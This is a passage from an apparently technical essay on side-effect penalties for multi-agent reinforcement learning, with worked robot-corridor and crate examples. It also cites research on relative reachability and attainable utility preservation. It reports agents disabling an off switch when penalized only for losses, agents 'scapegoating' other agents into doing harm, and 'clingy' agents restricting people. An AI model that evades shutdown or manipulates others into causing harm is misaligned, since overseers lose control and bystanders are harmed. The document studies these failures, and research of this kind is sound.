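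Two other versions can fail the first test, depending on how H treats gains. One considers only the worst-off person, so the robot can harm anyone else without penalty as long as somebody is still worse off. The other penalizes losses but ignores gains. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, six agents start from different places and want to play with a doll. Under the basic reward, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the version that ignores gains, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things harder for one of them. If H subtracts gains from losses, only the basic version is factored. If H counts only losses, the version that ignores gains is the correct one. A designer therefore has to decide how H treats gains before choosing a penalty.

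The results also depend on how much weight the agent gives to others. In one simulated world, an agent with no concern for others left with the only key to a factory, which stopped the next agent from working. A small weight on the next agent's return was enough to make it put the key back. With a large weight, it also carried materials for the next agent, and lost so much reward by doing so that the average reward of the two fell. In another simulated world, an agent with a weight of 10 on a neighbour's garden gave up 50 units of reward to build a fence that kept itself and one other agent out, although each crossing would have done only 20 units of harm.

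The method suits the corridor poorly because the robots there act at the same time and all of them may need to change. Suppose one robot learns while the other two stay in the corridor. Leaving would reduce harm by 8 but cost 15, so it stays too. If the designer doubles the weight on harm, the robot leaves, but the total cost rises from 32 to 39 because the other two still block the way. If all three robots learn with the doubled weight, each assuming that the others will stay, they all leave and the total is 45. In the best outcome, exactly two leave. Rustagi and Saisubramanian object more generally that the considerate reward can't avoid harm when several agents have to change their plans.

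This may also explain why the considerate reward did worse than no penalty on the TurtleBots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian suggest that the joint penalties were smaller with only two robots, which made each robot less cautious. Either way, the test provides little evidence about how the method performs in the setting Alamdari and colleagues designed it for.

### Choosing together instead of charging separately

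Another approach is to have agents that cause harm together choose their actions together. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) assume that total harm is a sum of terms, each depending on a small group of neighbouring agents. One member of each group keeps a table of the long-run harm from the group's joint actions. Before acting, each agent discards the actions that would reduce its task performance by more than the permitted slack. The agents then exchange messages to find the least harmful joint action among those that remain.

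No agent needs its own penalty in this scheme, but the designer could derive one from it by penalizing each agent for the full harm of every group it belongs to. This penalty equals total harm minus the terms for the other groups, which the agent can't affect, so it is exactly factored. In the building with ten corridors, it would reduce the noise variance from 1,701 to 126. It wouldn't help with a single corridor, where all three robots form one group and the penalty is the same as the team penalty.

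A joint decision can deal with redundant harm, which no individual penalty can do. In one of Choudhury and colleagues' simulations, painting robots cause a fixed amount of harm whenever more than one of them is in a narrow corridor. With three inside, every robot's difference penalty is zero, because the harm would remain if only that robot left. A group that compares joint plans can find the one in which two robots leave at once. Strict priority doesn't settle whether to send one robot through the corridor or none, since neither causes harm, so the group also needs a rule that breaks such ties in favour of the lower task cost.

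Choudhury and colleagues compared their method with one in which agents didn't coordinate and each received an equal share of its group's penalty. Under strict priority, an equal share and the full penalty favour the same changes by a single agent, so the comparison mainly tests the value of coordinating. With six robots pushing boxes over noisy floors, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects and equal shares about 50%. The coordinated robots also used less of their permitted slack, averaging 2.6% compared with 9.5%.

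The method did best with seven robots, reducing harm by 90%, but those robots used 36% of their slack. A third method gave each agent an individual penalty from an idealised source. It usually used less slack than coordination but reduced harm less, as one would expect when harm depends on combinations of actions.

These tests involved only four to seven agents, in groups fixed in advance, and agents had to see what their neighbours were doing. Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that this kind of joint optimisation can become intractable in large systems, and RECON's fixed penalties are much easier to distribute to 100 robots. The choice between the two approaches depends partly on whether harm stays within small groups. If it does, the coordination each agent needs may stay manageable even in a large system.

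Penalties can also reduce harm by discouraging cooperation. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that a side-effect penalty made language-model agents do fewer harmful favours for one another, partly because they helped one another less.

### Penalties designed for a single agent

The best-known side-effect penalties come from research on one agent acting alone, and treat everyone else as part of the surroundings. They don't require the designer to list the possible harms. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for making situations harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the agent is already there and in the usual version shrinks with the number of steps needed. If s is the agent's current state and s′ is a comparison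 state, such as the one that would have resulted from doing nothing, the penalty is

average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is large. Taking the maximum with zero, known as truncation, makes the penalty count losses but not gains.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q(s, a) is the best score the agent could achieve on that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

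sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, doing nothing)|,

which the designer then rescales and multiplies by a weight. Breaking expensive equipment affects many goals at once, so it produces a large penalty even if none of the goals mentions the equipment.

Both formulas resemble a difference penalty with inaction as the reference, but they measure the difference in the agent's own abilities and then modify it. Either feature can break the connection between the penalty and total harm.

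To see the effect of absolute values and truncation by themselves, suppose a designer applied them directly to H. A robot is standing in the corridor, and doing nothing means staying there. The table gives its penalty for leaving, and its penalty for staying is zero in every case.

| Other robots in the corridor | Change in H if it leaves | Difference penalty | With absolute value | With truncation |
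|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −24 | −24 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 | −8 | −8 | 8 | 0 |

The absolute value penalizes the robot for unblocking the corridor. With truncation, the penalty is zero whether the robot leaves or stays. Both versions fail the first test. They are safe only if the reference action is the least harmful one available whatever the others do. Every difference is then zero or positive, so neither operation changes anything. Inaction often meets this condition when an agent works alone among fragile objects, but not when the agent is already in the way or could prevent harm that others are about to cause.

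Krakovna and colleagues give a related example. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill the driver's coffee anyway, so a truncated penalty doesn't discourage the driver from spilling it. They see this as a reason to find a better comparison than inaction. A plain difference would also solve the problem, because it would subtract the same crash from every action, and keeping the coffee in the cup would still score better than spilling it. An absolute value could make things worse, since a car with spilled coffee is closer to the outcome of the crash than a car without.

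The same analysis helps with what the two groups call offsetting. An agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. In some designs, the agent then puts the vase back, so it breaks after all. Both groups attribute this to comparing the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, where the vase is broken. But in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, some truncated penalties avoided offsetting with that same comparison, while all the absolute ones produced it. The comparison causes trouble because the penalty treats an improvement on that world as a deviation. If the penalty were the plain difference in harm between the two worlds, the agent would get credit for as long as the vase stayed intact.

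Both groups instead preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which prevented offsetting in their tests. This comparison makes the reference depend on the agent's earlier actions, so over a whole plan it no longer meets the condition for a difference penalty. A robot could enter the corridor while it was empty, wait until it and a second robot together blocked the way, and then leave. A plain step-by-step difference would give it no penalty for entering or staying and a credit of 24 for leaving. Truncation removes this undeserved credit but also removes the incentive to leave.

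Turner and colleagues had a good reason to use absolute values. If only losses count, an agent that is about to be switched off can disable the switch without a penalty, because staying on increases what it can achieve. In their tests, the main version of their penalty succeeded in all five small grid worlds, while an agent penalized only for decreases disabled the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the results of the agent's actions with what would have happened if it had never acted, but noted that penalizing increases can also stop an agent from making desirable changes. A designer who wants both kinds of protection could use a plain difference for harm to others and keep the absolute value for changes in the agent's own power.

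A more basic problem for a team is that these penalties measure what the agent itself can do. When two robots block the workers' way, each robot can still reach everywhere it could before, so its penalty may be close to zero while total harm is 24. Conversely, a robot that gives its only key to a colleague loses options without harming anyone. Such penalties can be fairly learnable because other agents affect them only by changing what the robot itself can do, but for the same reason they needn't match total harm.

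Alamdari and colleagues' kitchen experiments show what goes wrong when an agent considers only its own abilities. They compared their considerate reward with a version in which the agent considered how well it could do the next person's task itself. When the agent and the next person had the same abilities, both versions closed the fridge and saved the food. In another test, the first cook used peanuts and the next was allergic to them. The agent that considered only its own abilities gave the kitchen an ordinary clean, which took one step and left the next cook unable to work. The considerate agent spent two steps disinfecting it. In a third test, the agent that considered only its own abilities was tall and put the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter cook who came next needed an extra step to get it.

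A penalty that uses absolute values can catch some harm of this kind by accident. A robot that keeps the only key to a shared room gains options at everyone else's expense. Attainable utility preservation penalizes this gain, though relative reachability does not. But the penalty depends on how much the robot gained, which may be very different from how much the others lost.

Later methods have kept parts of both designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step and penalizes only negative effects, so it too gives no credit for reducing harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the absolute value but replaces the agent's own abilities with scores from outside overseers. It also allows the reference to be the action that minimizes a known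 measure of harm, which is the case where an absolute value does no damage.

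## Estimating the penalty when an agent sees only part of the system

In the corridor example, a headcount gives both figures a difference penalty needs: the actual harm and the reference term. In a real warehouse, a robot on the detour may not know who is in the corridor, and a monitor may have cameras in only some of the aisles. The designer must then estimate the penalty, and a poor estimate can lose the advantage of a good signal, as the critic's estimate did in Moghaddasi's wildfire simulation.

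### Which errors do damage

Let e(a, b) be the error in the estimated penalty when the agent takes action a and the others do b. If the agent switches from a′ to a,

change in estimated penalty = change in H + e(a, b) − e(a′, b).

If the error is the same for both actions, the last two terms cancel and the penalty is still exactly factored. This holds even if the error varies with what the other agents do, although that variation usually adds noise. If the error varies with the agent's own action, the agent's incentive is wrong by e(a, b) − e(a′, b). The penalty still ranks the two actions correctly as long as this difference is smaller than the difference in harm, so an error too small to matter when a robot crushes a parcel may reverse the ranking when the robot only scratches it. If two actions are equally harmful, any difference in the error makes the penalty favor one of them.

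It is therefore safer to measure the actual harm and estimate only the reference term. To allow this, a monitor can broadcast one number, the total harm, to every agent. The penalty then stays exactly factored even if the estimate of the reference term is very poor, as long as the agent's own action doesn't affect that estimate.

This condition is easy to break, because where an agent goes often determines what it can see. Suppose a robot in the corridor sees everyone else there, but a robot on the detour sees nobody. Each robot's penalty is the broadcast total minus the harm that the robots it can see would have caused without it. If two robots are in the corridor, the third robot's penalty is 32 − 24 = 8 for entering and 24 − 0 = 24 for taking the detour. Entering lowers its penalty by 16, although it raises total harm by 8. A camera that gives the robot the same information on either route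 would solve the problem.

### Ignoring or estimating the unseen agents

Agogino and Tumer (2006), in *Handling communication restrictions and team formation in congestion games*, compared four ways of computing a difference reward with limited information. The designer can either ignore the unseen agents or estimate what they are doing, and can apply either method to the reference term alone or to both terms. In the corridor, if robot A can see robot B but not robot C, and all three choose routes by coin toss, a designer who estimates C's behavior averages the harm over C's two possible routes.

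| How the designer computes A's penalty | Mean effect of entering | Noise variance | Learnability | Comparisons with the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 14 | 54 | 1.91 | 4 of 4 |
| Measured harm, reference term ignores C | 14 | 126 | 1.25 | 4 of 4 |
| Measured harm, reference term estimates C | 14 | 78 | 1.59 | 4 of 4 |
| Both terms ignore C | 12 | 72 | 1.41 | 3 of 4 |
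| Both terms estimate C | 14 | 2 | 9.90 | 3 of 4 |

Ignoring C in the reference term alone gives the team penalty, because B by itself would cause no harm, so nothing is subtracted. Estimating C in both terms makes the penalty for entering the corridor 12 or 16, depending on where B is, so there is little noise. But A is then penalized 12 even when the corridor is empty. Ignoring C in both terms gives A no penalty for joining C and causing 24 units of harm.

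When a detour costs 15, the two penalties in the last rows both make A enter the corridor if B is out of it and leave if B is in it. If B likewise sees only C, and C sees only A, the robots cycle forever, which cannot happen with an exactly factored penalty. For example, if A starts alone in the corridor, B enters, A leaves, C enters, B leaves, and so on, with the total cost alternating between 30 and 39.

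Agogino and Tumer tested their four rewards on a bar problem with 100 agents, each of which could observe only a fraction of the others. To estimate the attendance, an agent scaled up the headcount it could see, so one that saw a quarter of the others multiplied by four. The reward that used this estimate in both terms did best at most levels of communication, with results up to 75% closer to the optimum than those of other rewards that used the same information. The reward that ignored the unseen agents in both terms did worst, because it made every bar look emptier than it was. When agents with this reward could see 70% of the others, they improved at first, but as they kept learning "to do the wrong thing successfully", in Agogino and Tumer's words, they got worse.

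The rewards that used the broadcast total avoided this problem, but noise soon stopped the agents from improving. When the reference term ignored the unseen agents, agents that saw half of the others did worse than agents that saw 5%, because the figure they subtracted was large but still wrong. The broadcast total was still the best choice when there was very little communication. Tumer, in *Overcoming Communication Restrictions in Collectives*, puts the threshold at roughly 10%.

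Scaling up a headcount works much better with 100 agents than with three. If A assumed that C always does the same as B, its penalty for entering would be 0 or 8, both less than 15, so A would always enter. If the other robots used the same rule, all three would enter the corridor. *All learning is Local* (Chang, Ho and Kaelbling, 2003) uses a more careful estimator, a Kalman filter, which tracks a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Each agent uses the filter to build a training signal from its own limited view of the system.

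Agents can also pool what they see. In Agogino and Tumer's tests, members of a team shared their information and received the same reward. Teams of about five or ten agents usually did best. Smaller teams saw too little, and in larger ones each agent found it harder to tell its own effect from its teammates'.

### The rover experiments

The main evidence on partly observed difference rewards is now fairly old. In *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, Agogino and Tumer (2008) simulated 30 rovers that explored a flat area for 15 steps at a time. Their earlier paper, *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* (2005), describes the setting. The rovers tried to approach points of interest, and only the closest rover to each point counted towards the system's score. A small neural network steered each rover, with random errors of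 10% added to its movements.

The 2008 study compared four rewards over 200 episodes and repeated each test 30 times. The first two were the system-wide reward and the full difference reward. The third, a local reward, gave a rover credit for everything it observed, even if another rover was closer. The fourth was a partly observed difference reward, which used about 3% of the information about the rovers' locations.

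In the static world, the points of interest stayed in place, with one valuable point on one side of the area and 15 less valuable ones on the other. The partly observed difference reward did better here than the full one. The 2005 account suggests that this was because it was more learnable than the full version and much better aligned with the system's score than the local reward was.

In the changing world, 100 points of equal value moved to new random positions in every episode, so the rovers had to learn a general way of exploring. The full difference reward now worked best, and rovers trained on the local reward did worse than rovers that acted at random. With so many scattered points, rovers may more often have taken credit for points to which an unseen rover was closest, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

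A small loss of alignment can therefore be worth accepting to reduce noise, but a designer can't assume it will be. A designer who tested the rewards only in the static world would have chosen the partly observed version and lost performance as soon as the layout changed. The rover experiments, like Wolpert and Lawson's simulations, measured only average performance, which can hide rare but serious harm.

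### Learning a model of total harm

If nobody has a formula for total harm, a designer can train a model to predict it from the agents' actions and then use the model to estimate the counterfactual. Proper and Tumer (2012), in *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, did this for simulated air traffic. Their agents were fixed points on the approaches to busy airports, and each one set the spacing between the aircraft that passed it. The agents had to minimise a combination of delays and congestion. Proper and Tumer trained neural networks on 10,000 random examples and computed each agent's difference reward by setting its spacing to zero in the model.

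*Multiagent Learning with a Noisy Global Reward Signal* (Proper and Tumer, 2013) reports that learned models reduced air traffic costs by 25% compared with the system-wide reward, and raised the reward in a bar problem by nearly 200%. In the largest test, with 395 agents, 400 airports and 14,295 flights, the estimated difference reward did far better than the system-wide reward or a local one.

A model can predict the total harm well and still predict differences poorly. Suppose a warehouse has a total harm of about 2,000 and the model is always within 1% of it. Each prediction can be off by about 20, so the difference between two predictions can be off by about 40, more than any robot's marginal harm in the corridor. Usually the errors partly cancel because the two joint plans are nearly identical, but the designer has to check that they do. Oliehoek makes a similar point about policy-gradient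 methods in *AAMAS’21*. Subtraction requires quite an accurate function, so he and his co-authors subtract within the immediate reward, which is easier to learn than the long-run values that COMA uses.

Splitting the model into separate parts also reduces errors in the estimate. Proper and Tumer used a separate network for each airport, with only the actions of the agents around that airport as inputs. When one agent's action changes, the predictions for the other airports stay the same and cancel exactly, along with their errors. A warehouse designer could model each corridor separately for the same reason. The training data also need to include enough harmful situations. If two robots rarely meet in the corridor, 10,000 random examples may contain few blockages, and the model may learn that entering is harmless.

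### Learning from the broadcast total alone

Colby and colleagues wanted a method that needed no view of the other agents. Each agent keeps a private estimate of the system's total, based only on its own situation and action. Its signal is

broadcast total − private estimate of the total for a default action.

Colby, Curran and Tumer (2015), in *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Information*, tested local estimates of the difference reward on a bar problem with 1,000 agents. Agents learned more slowly than with the exact difference reward, but their final results were nearly the same, and almost ten times better than with the system-wide reward.

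It isn't obvious why the private estimate worked so well. In the bar problem, it is a running average of past totals from the times when the agent took its default action. If a corridor robot used the detour as its default while everyone tossed coins, this average would be about 6. Subtracting 6 from the team penalty every day leaves the noise variance at 126 and the learnability at 1.25. The method can't cancel what the other robots do on a particular day, because the total is the only information available about that day. Part of the gain may have come from how the agents explored, since a simple learner can be more likely to try other actions when its signal is centred near zero than when it is always positive.

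The results were weaker in a rover world. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016) found that agents using the approximate signal performed 88% as well as agents using the exact one with 10 rovers, and 79% as well with 100. They still performed 23% and 49% better, respectively, than agents using the system-wide reward.

Colby and colleagues also checked alignment directly. They generated a million random states, moved one rover in each, and compared the change in the system's score with the change in the rover's private estimate. The two changes agreed in direction 94% of the time with 10 rovers and 78% of the time with 100. Performance and alignment fell together, but as Colby and colleagues acknowledge, two cases are too few to establish a relationship. They tested the private estimate alone, whereas the agents trained on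 the broadcast total minus that estimate. A reviewer should test the exact signal the agents receive.

### Counting only the harm an agent can affect

Sometimes the designer can't observe everything but does know which agents can affect one another. Le and Ta (2026) start from a local reward for each agent in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, and the team's objective is the sum of these rewards. A dependence graph has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can influence the second's next situation. The arrows can change as the agents move.

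The graph determines which rewards the method counts and from which step. If robot A can affect robot B, and B can affect C, then A's action can affect C after two steps but not after one, so A's training signal includes C's rewards only from the second step onwards. A couldn't have influenced the earlier rewards, so leaving them out removes their noise without changing A's average adjustment. Applied to penalties, this means counting each local harm against an agent only from the first step at which its action could have contributed.

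With a correct graph, the designer loses no alignment and may need much less data. Le and Ta's upper limits on the samples needed contain a factor of N² for N agents under the ordinary shared reward. With the graph, this factor becomes a sum over all pairs of agents, which shrinks as their influence on each other becomes more remote. The sum is close to N² if all agents affect each other immediately, and N if none affect each other. So 100 independent agents could need up to 100 times fewer samples, while three robots in the same corridor would need almost as many as before.

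When the graph is unknown, Le and Ta learn it with two models that predict an agent's action. The first uses only that agent's own situation. The second also uses another agent's situation before and after the action. If this extra information reduces the uncertainty about the action by more than a tenth, they draw an arrow between the two agents.

The tests of the learned graphs used six foraging tasks, in which agents sometimes have to cooperate to collect food. IPPO and MAPPO are standard learning methods. The scores are averages of the middle half of the results.

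| Learning method | Local reward | Shared reward | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The learned graph did almost as well as one based on knowledge of the task, which connected nearby agents. The learned graph brought no improvement on SMAClite, a set of simulated battles. Le and Ta acknowledge that their method of learning the graph may fail where an agent's situation matters more to the other agents than its actions do.

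A missing arrow causes an error that varies with the agent's own action, because the agent isn't penalized for harm it could have avoided. Le and Ta prove that the error in the training signal is limited by how much the missing influences change what happens next. But the limit is loose over long periods. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step and a missing influence that changes the next step's probabilities by 0.01, the limit is about 99 times the largest possible reward, ignoring constants.

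The limit also depends on the worst case, whereas the learned graph depends on what the models learn from typical data. Le and Ta suggest that interference from agents outside the graph may be negligible if it is rare. This assumption is reasonable for foraging but risky for side effects. If a forklift crosses a robot's path once in 10,000 steps and a collision does 50,000 units of harm, the graph may have no arrow for the interaction that matters most.

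### An audit for a reviewer

A reviewer can test any of these estimates before the agents train on them. Because this audit happens only occasionally, it can use more information than the agents will have, such as full records or a simulator. Its harm figures need to come from a source independent of the penalty. Checking a learned penalty against the model that produced it would not show whether it is accurate, which is why Cheng and colleagues replayed real auctions to check theirs.

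1. Collect joint states from records, from random sampling and from known incidents and near misses.
2. In each state, change one agent's action and hold the others' fixed. Record the change in the penalty and the change in total harm, using the same random events for both runs.
3. Then hold that agent's action fixed and change the others'. Record how much the penalty moves, and compare this with the movement in step 2 to estimate learnability.
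4. Divide the states into regions by features that could affect harm, such as the number of robots nearby or the distance to the nearest worker, and compute both measures in each region.
5. For every region, report the share of comparisons with the wrong direction, the largest error in size and the amount of harm that the penalty missed.

Agogino and Tumer introduced the regional part of this method for their rovers. They mapped both properties, with nearness to points of interest on one axis and to other rovers on the other. The maps showed that the local reward moved in the opposite direction from the system's score in much of one region, which a single average could have hidden. In the changing world, the method selected good rewards about 100 times faster than full training runs.

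The corridor example shows why the audit should include the amount of harm. When robot A can't see C, a penalty that ignores C in both terms and one that estimates C in both terms each get the direction right in three of four comparisons. But the penalty that estimates C is wrong only when the corridor is empty, and it misses no harm. The penalty that ignores C misses 24 of the 56 units of marginal harm across the four comparisons (43%).

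If the reviewer has no simulator, the designer can switch one robot's route on randomly chosen days and measure the harm. This gives the average effect in each region instead of the effect in each state. The reviewer should also repeat the audit after training, because agents move towards situations with low penalties, including penalties that are low by mistake.

Random sampling is least useful for rare, serious harm. If a dangerous combination occurs in one state out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 states has a 90% chance of missing it. The reviewer should construct such states deliberately, such as by placing a forklift at a crossing just as a robot arrives, and test them as a separate region. About 300 independent comparisons in that region without a mistake would give 95% confidence that the penalty has the wrong direction in fewer than 1% of its states. If each mistake could injure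 someone, even 1% may be too many, and a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such comparisons.

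## When other agents react to what the agent does

Suppose robot A has to move a crate across a garden. A can carry the crate round the flower bed, which takes 6 extra units of time and energy, or straight across it, which does 10 units of harm. A can also spend 1 unit asking robot B to take the crate, and B will go straight across. The tests so far change A's action and hold B's fixed. If A hadn't asked but B had still carried the crate over the flowers, the harm would have been 10, so A's difference penalty for asking is 10 − 10 = 0. But B crossed the bed only because A asked. If the comparison lets B's action change as well, there is no harm without the request, and A's penalty is 10.

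| A's choice | Extra cost to A | Total harm H | A's cost plus penalty, B's action fixed | A's cost plus penalty, B free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the crate round | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Carry it straight across | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

With B's action fixed, A asks B and the flowers suffer. With B free to respond, A takes the crate round.

The designer could leave A's penalty unchanged and rely on B's. B's difference penalty for crossing the bed is 10, so B has a reason to refuse unless the job is worth more than 10 to B. This works if the scheme covers B and B knows about the flowers. If B belongs to another firm or is a person, neither A nor B is penalized for the harm.

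### A reference term that the agent can change

The measured harm already includes B's response, so the mistake must be in the reference term. With B's action fixed, the reference term is 10 when A asks and 0 when it doesn't. A difference penalty is exactly factored only if the agent's action can't affect the reference term, but here A affects it by changing what B does. The team penalty subtracts no reference term, so it doesn't have this problem.

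An audit that holds B's action fixed will miss the error, because neither total harm nor A's penalty changes, so the penalty passes. The reviewer has to change A's action, let the other agents respond, and then compare the change in total harm with the change in A's penalty. This holds B's rule fixed ("carry whatever A asks me to carry") instead of its action. The definition of factored still applies, with the others' rules in place of their actions.

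The same error can change the outcome in the corridor. Suppose the three robots choose in turn, and each sees what the earlier ones did. A enters first. If B follows, entering as the third robot would add only 8 to the harm and save C a detour of 15, so C enters too. If B takes the detour, entering would add 24 to the harm, so C takes the detour as well.

| B's choice | C's response | Total harm H | B's penalty, C's action fixed | B's penalty, C free to respond | Total cost |
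|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Corridor | 32 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Detour | Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

With C's action held fixed, B's penalty for entering is 8. That is less than the 15 for the detour, so B enters, and the total is 32. Including C's response raises the penalty to 32, so B stays out and the total falls to 30, which is the best total.

Responses also weaken an earlier guarantee. An exactly factored penalty aligned each robot's own cost with the total because one robot's choice didn't change the others' task costs. Now B's choice decides whether C makes a detour. If each detour added 20, the best plan would be for all three to enter, for a total of 32. But B would compare its penalty of 32 with a detour of 20 and stay out. C would then stay out too, and the total would be 40. As with robots that delay one another, the remedy is to compute the difference from the total cost.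 B would then compare 32 with 40 and enter.

Including other agents' responses usually means replacing the agent's action and rerunning everything that follows, once for each agent. Wolpert and Lawson found a way to avoid these reruns in linear systems, where each agent's first move makes a separate contribution to the final state. The designer subtracts the agent's whole contribution, including the part that passed through other components, from the final state that actually occurred. One real run is then enough for every agent. The crate example isn't linear if B helps only when B is free, because the effect of A's request then depends on what B was doing.

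### Restricting others or using them

Once A's penalty includes other agents' responses, A has a reason to control those responses. Suppose A delivers a spade to a gardener, who digs up some plants H counts as worth keeping. The plants would have survived without the delivery, so A's penalty includes their loss. A could avoid the penalty by withholding the spade, or by delivering it and locking the gate to the flower bed. Side-effects researchers call such an agent "clingy", because it limits other people's effects as well as its own.

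If the designer exempts A from penalties for other agents' responses, A can get them to do the harm instead, as it did with the crate. This is usually called "scapegoating". The exemption is safe only if A can't manipulate anyone, which is a strong assumption about a capable agent.

To separate A's effects from other agents' decisions, a designer might compare the actual outcome with one in which A did nothing but the others behaved as they did after seeing A act. This exempts A when it asks B to cross the flower bed. But suppose A unlocks a shed, and B takes out a mower and drives it over the flowers. In the imagined world the shed is still locked, so B can't get the mower and the flowers survive. A therefore gets the full penalty for B's decision. The comparison treats persuading B and equipping B differently, although both led to the same harm.

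A more elaborate comparison could exempt A in both cases, but it would still have to handle threats. Suppose B crosses the bed if A asks politely, and also if A threatens to ram B. Total harm is 10 if A sends either message and 0 if it sends neither. A penalty computed only from H and B's responses must be the same for both messages, even though most people would hold A responsible for the threat. To distinguish them, the designer has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

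Causal methods can at least show how the harm came about. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) measures the part of an action's effect that reaches the outcome through a chosen set of other agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits an action's total effect into the part that passes through agents' later actions and the part that passes through changes in the surroundings. In the crate example, all 10 units pass through B. A designer could use such a measure to penalize A for harm that passes through other robots but not for harm that passes through people. A would then have no reason to lock the gardener out, but it could still get the gardener to do the damage for it.

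### Blocking another agent's harmful act

A simpler argument doesn't depend on anyone's response. Suppose B is about to cross the flower bed on an errand of its own, and A can park in B's way. Total harm is 10 if A stands aside and 0 if A blocks B. A factored penalty is higher whenever harm is higher, so it must be lower when A blocks B. Changing the reference term won't help, because every factored penalty puts these two actions in the same order, and a more accurate estimate of harm would only make A block B more reliably.

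The designer wants this if B is a runaway mower, but not if B is the gardener on the way to replant the bed. To fix this, the designer can change H, either by leaving out changes that the gardener is entitled to make or by counting the blocking itself as harm. If blocking a person counts as 4 units of harm, A will still block the gardener to prevent 10. If it counts as 12, A will stand aside, but it will still step in front of a person to prevent an accident that counts as 500. This number sets how much harm justifies interfering with someone, and the designer can't find it by measuring flower beds more accurately.

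Shutting people out is itself a large effect, so a penalty that covered it might make an agent careful about influencing people at all. This is the best reply to the claim that an agent answerable for everything must become clingy. But the effect is hard to measure. Suppose a robot's designer compares what people do with what they would have done if the robot had never acted. If the robot repairs a footbridge, people start to cross it, and each crossing counts as a difference. The robot could then reduce its penalty by closing the bridge again. People might also react if the robot never acted, since its owners would probably replace a robot that did nothing with another one.

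Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevents this, as it did with the vase on the conveyor belt. But to catch delayed harm, the designer has to forecast people's reactions at the moment of the repair and include them in the penalty. The robot will then prefer actions that people react to less. There is disagreement about whether this is desirable. It discourages the robot from working through other people, but also gives it a reason to limit their reactions in advance.

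### Ignoring harm that would happen anyway

Researchers have tested agents for this kind of interference in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer who will eat it. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents using relative reachability or attainable utility preservation took the dish off the belt when the penalty compared the present state with the starting state. Eating the sushi is irreversible, and the penalty didn't distinguish the customer's irreversible actions from the agent's.

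Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, defined when a signal that discourages side effects gives the agent an incentive to interfere. The designer removes the task reward, leaving only that signal, and chooses a default course of action, such as doing nothing. The incentive exists if any other behaviour then scores better than the default.

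The signal they examined rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In their smallest example, the environment by default changes irreversibly from one state to another, and a future task requires the agent to reach one of the two states. Preventing the change keeps both tasks possible. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the agent gains by preventing it unless the task that requires the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the other.

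Their remedy gives the agent credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would also be achievable after the default course of action. The customer would have eaten the sushi by default, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. They proved that the remedy removes the incentive to interfere when nothing happens at random. In the sushi test, the agent interfered once per episode without the remedy and never with it. When a neural network estimated the values, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the remedy and 0.05 times with it. The remedy didn't increase side effects in any of the other tests.

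This is consistent with the argument about blocking, because the corrected signal counts, roughly, only harm beyond what would have happened by default, so it isn't factored for all harm. An agent using it would have no reason to lock out the gardener, but also no reason to stop the runaway mower. That may be right for a robot among people who can look after themselves, but it is a poor choice for a safety monitor, whose job is to prevent harm that would happen by default.

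The designer also has to decide when the default begins. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the door to leave a house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Comparing the forecast effects of each action with those of doing nothing at that step penalizes the agent when it opens the door. After that, the default includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The same would happen if A left a gate open and B later drove through it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the default from the start of the episode, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the step-by-step comparison, on the grounds that it penalizes the effects of each action only once and never penalizes inaction.

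### Sequential Aristocrat Utility

Where A should answer for later agents' responses, the designer needs a reference term that A can't change through them. Deshmukh and colleagues derive one for teams whose members act in a fixed order and see what the earlier members did. Unlike the ordinary aristocrat utility, their version, Sequential Aristocrat Utility, holds only the earlier agents' actions fixed. It averages over the agent's own possible actions and over how the later agents would respond to each. Written as a penalty, it is

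penalty = H − (expected H, given only the earlier agents' actions).

Averaged over the later agents' responses, this gives the signal that each agent learns from:

(expected H, given the earlier actions and the agent's own) − (expected H, given only the earlier actions).

Suppose A asks B to take the crate half the time and otherwise carries it round, and that B agrees to 80% of requests.

| Action | Expected harm after the action | Reference term | Averaged penalty |
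|---|---|---|---|
| A asks | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| A carries the crate round | 0 | 4 | −4 |
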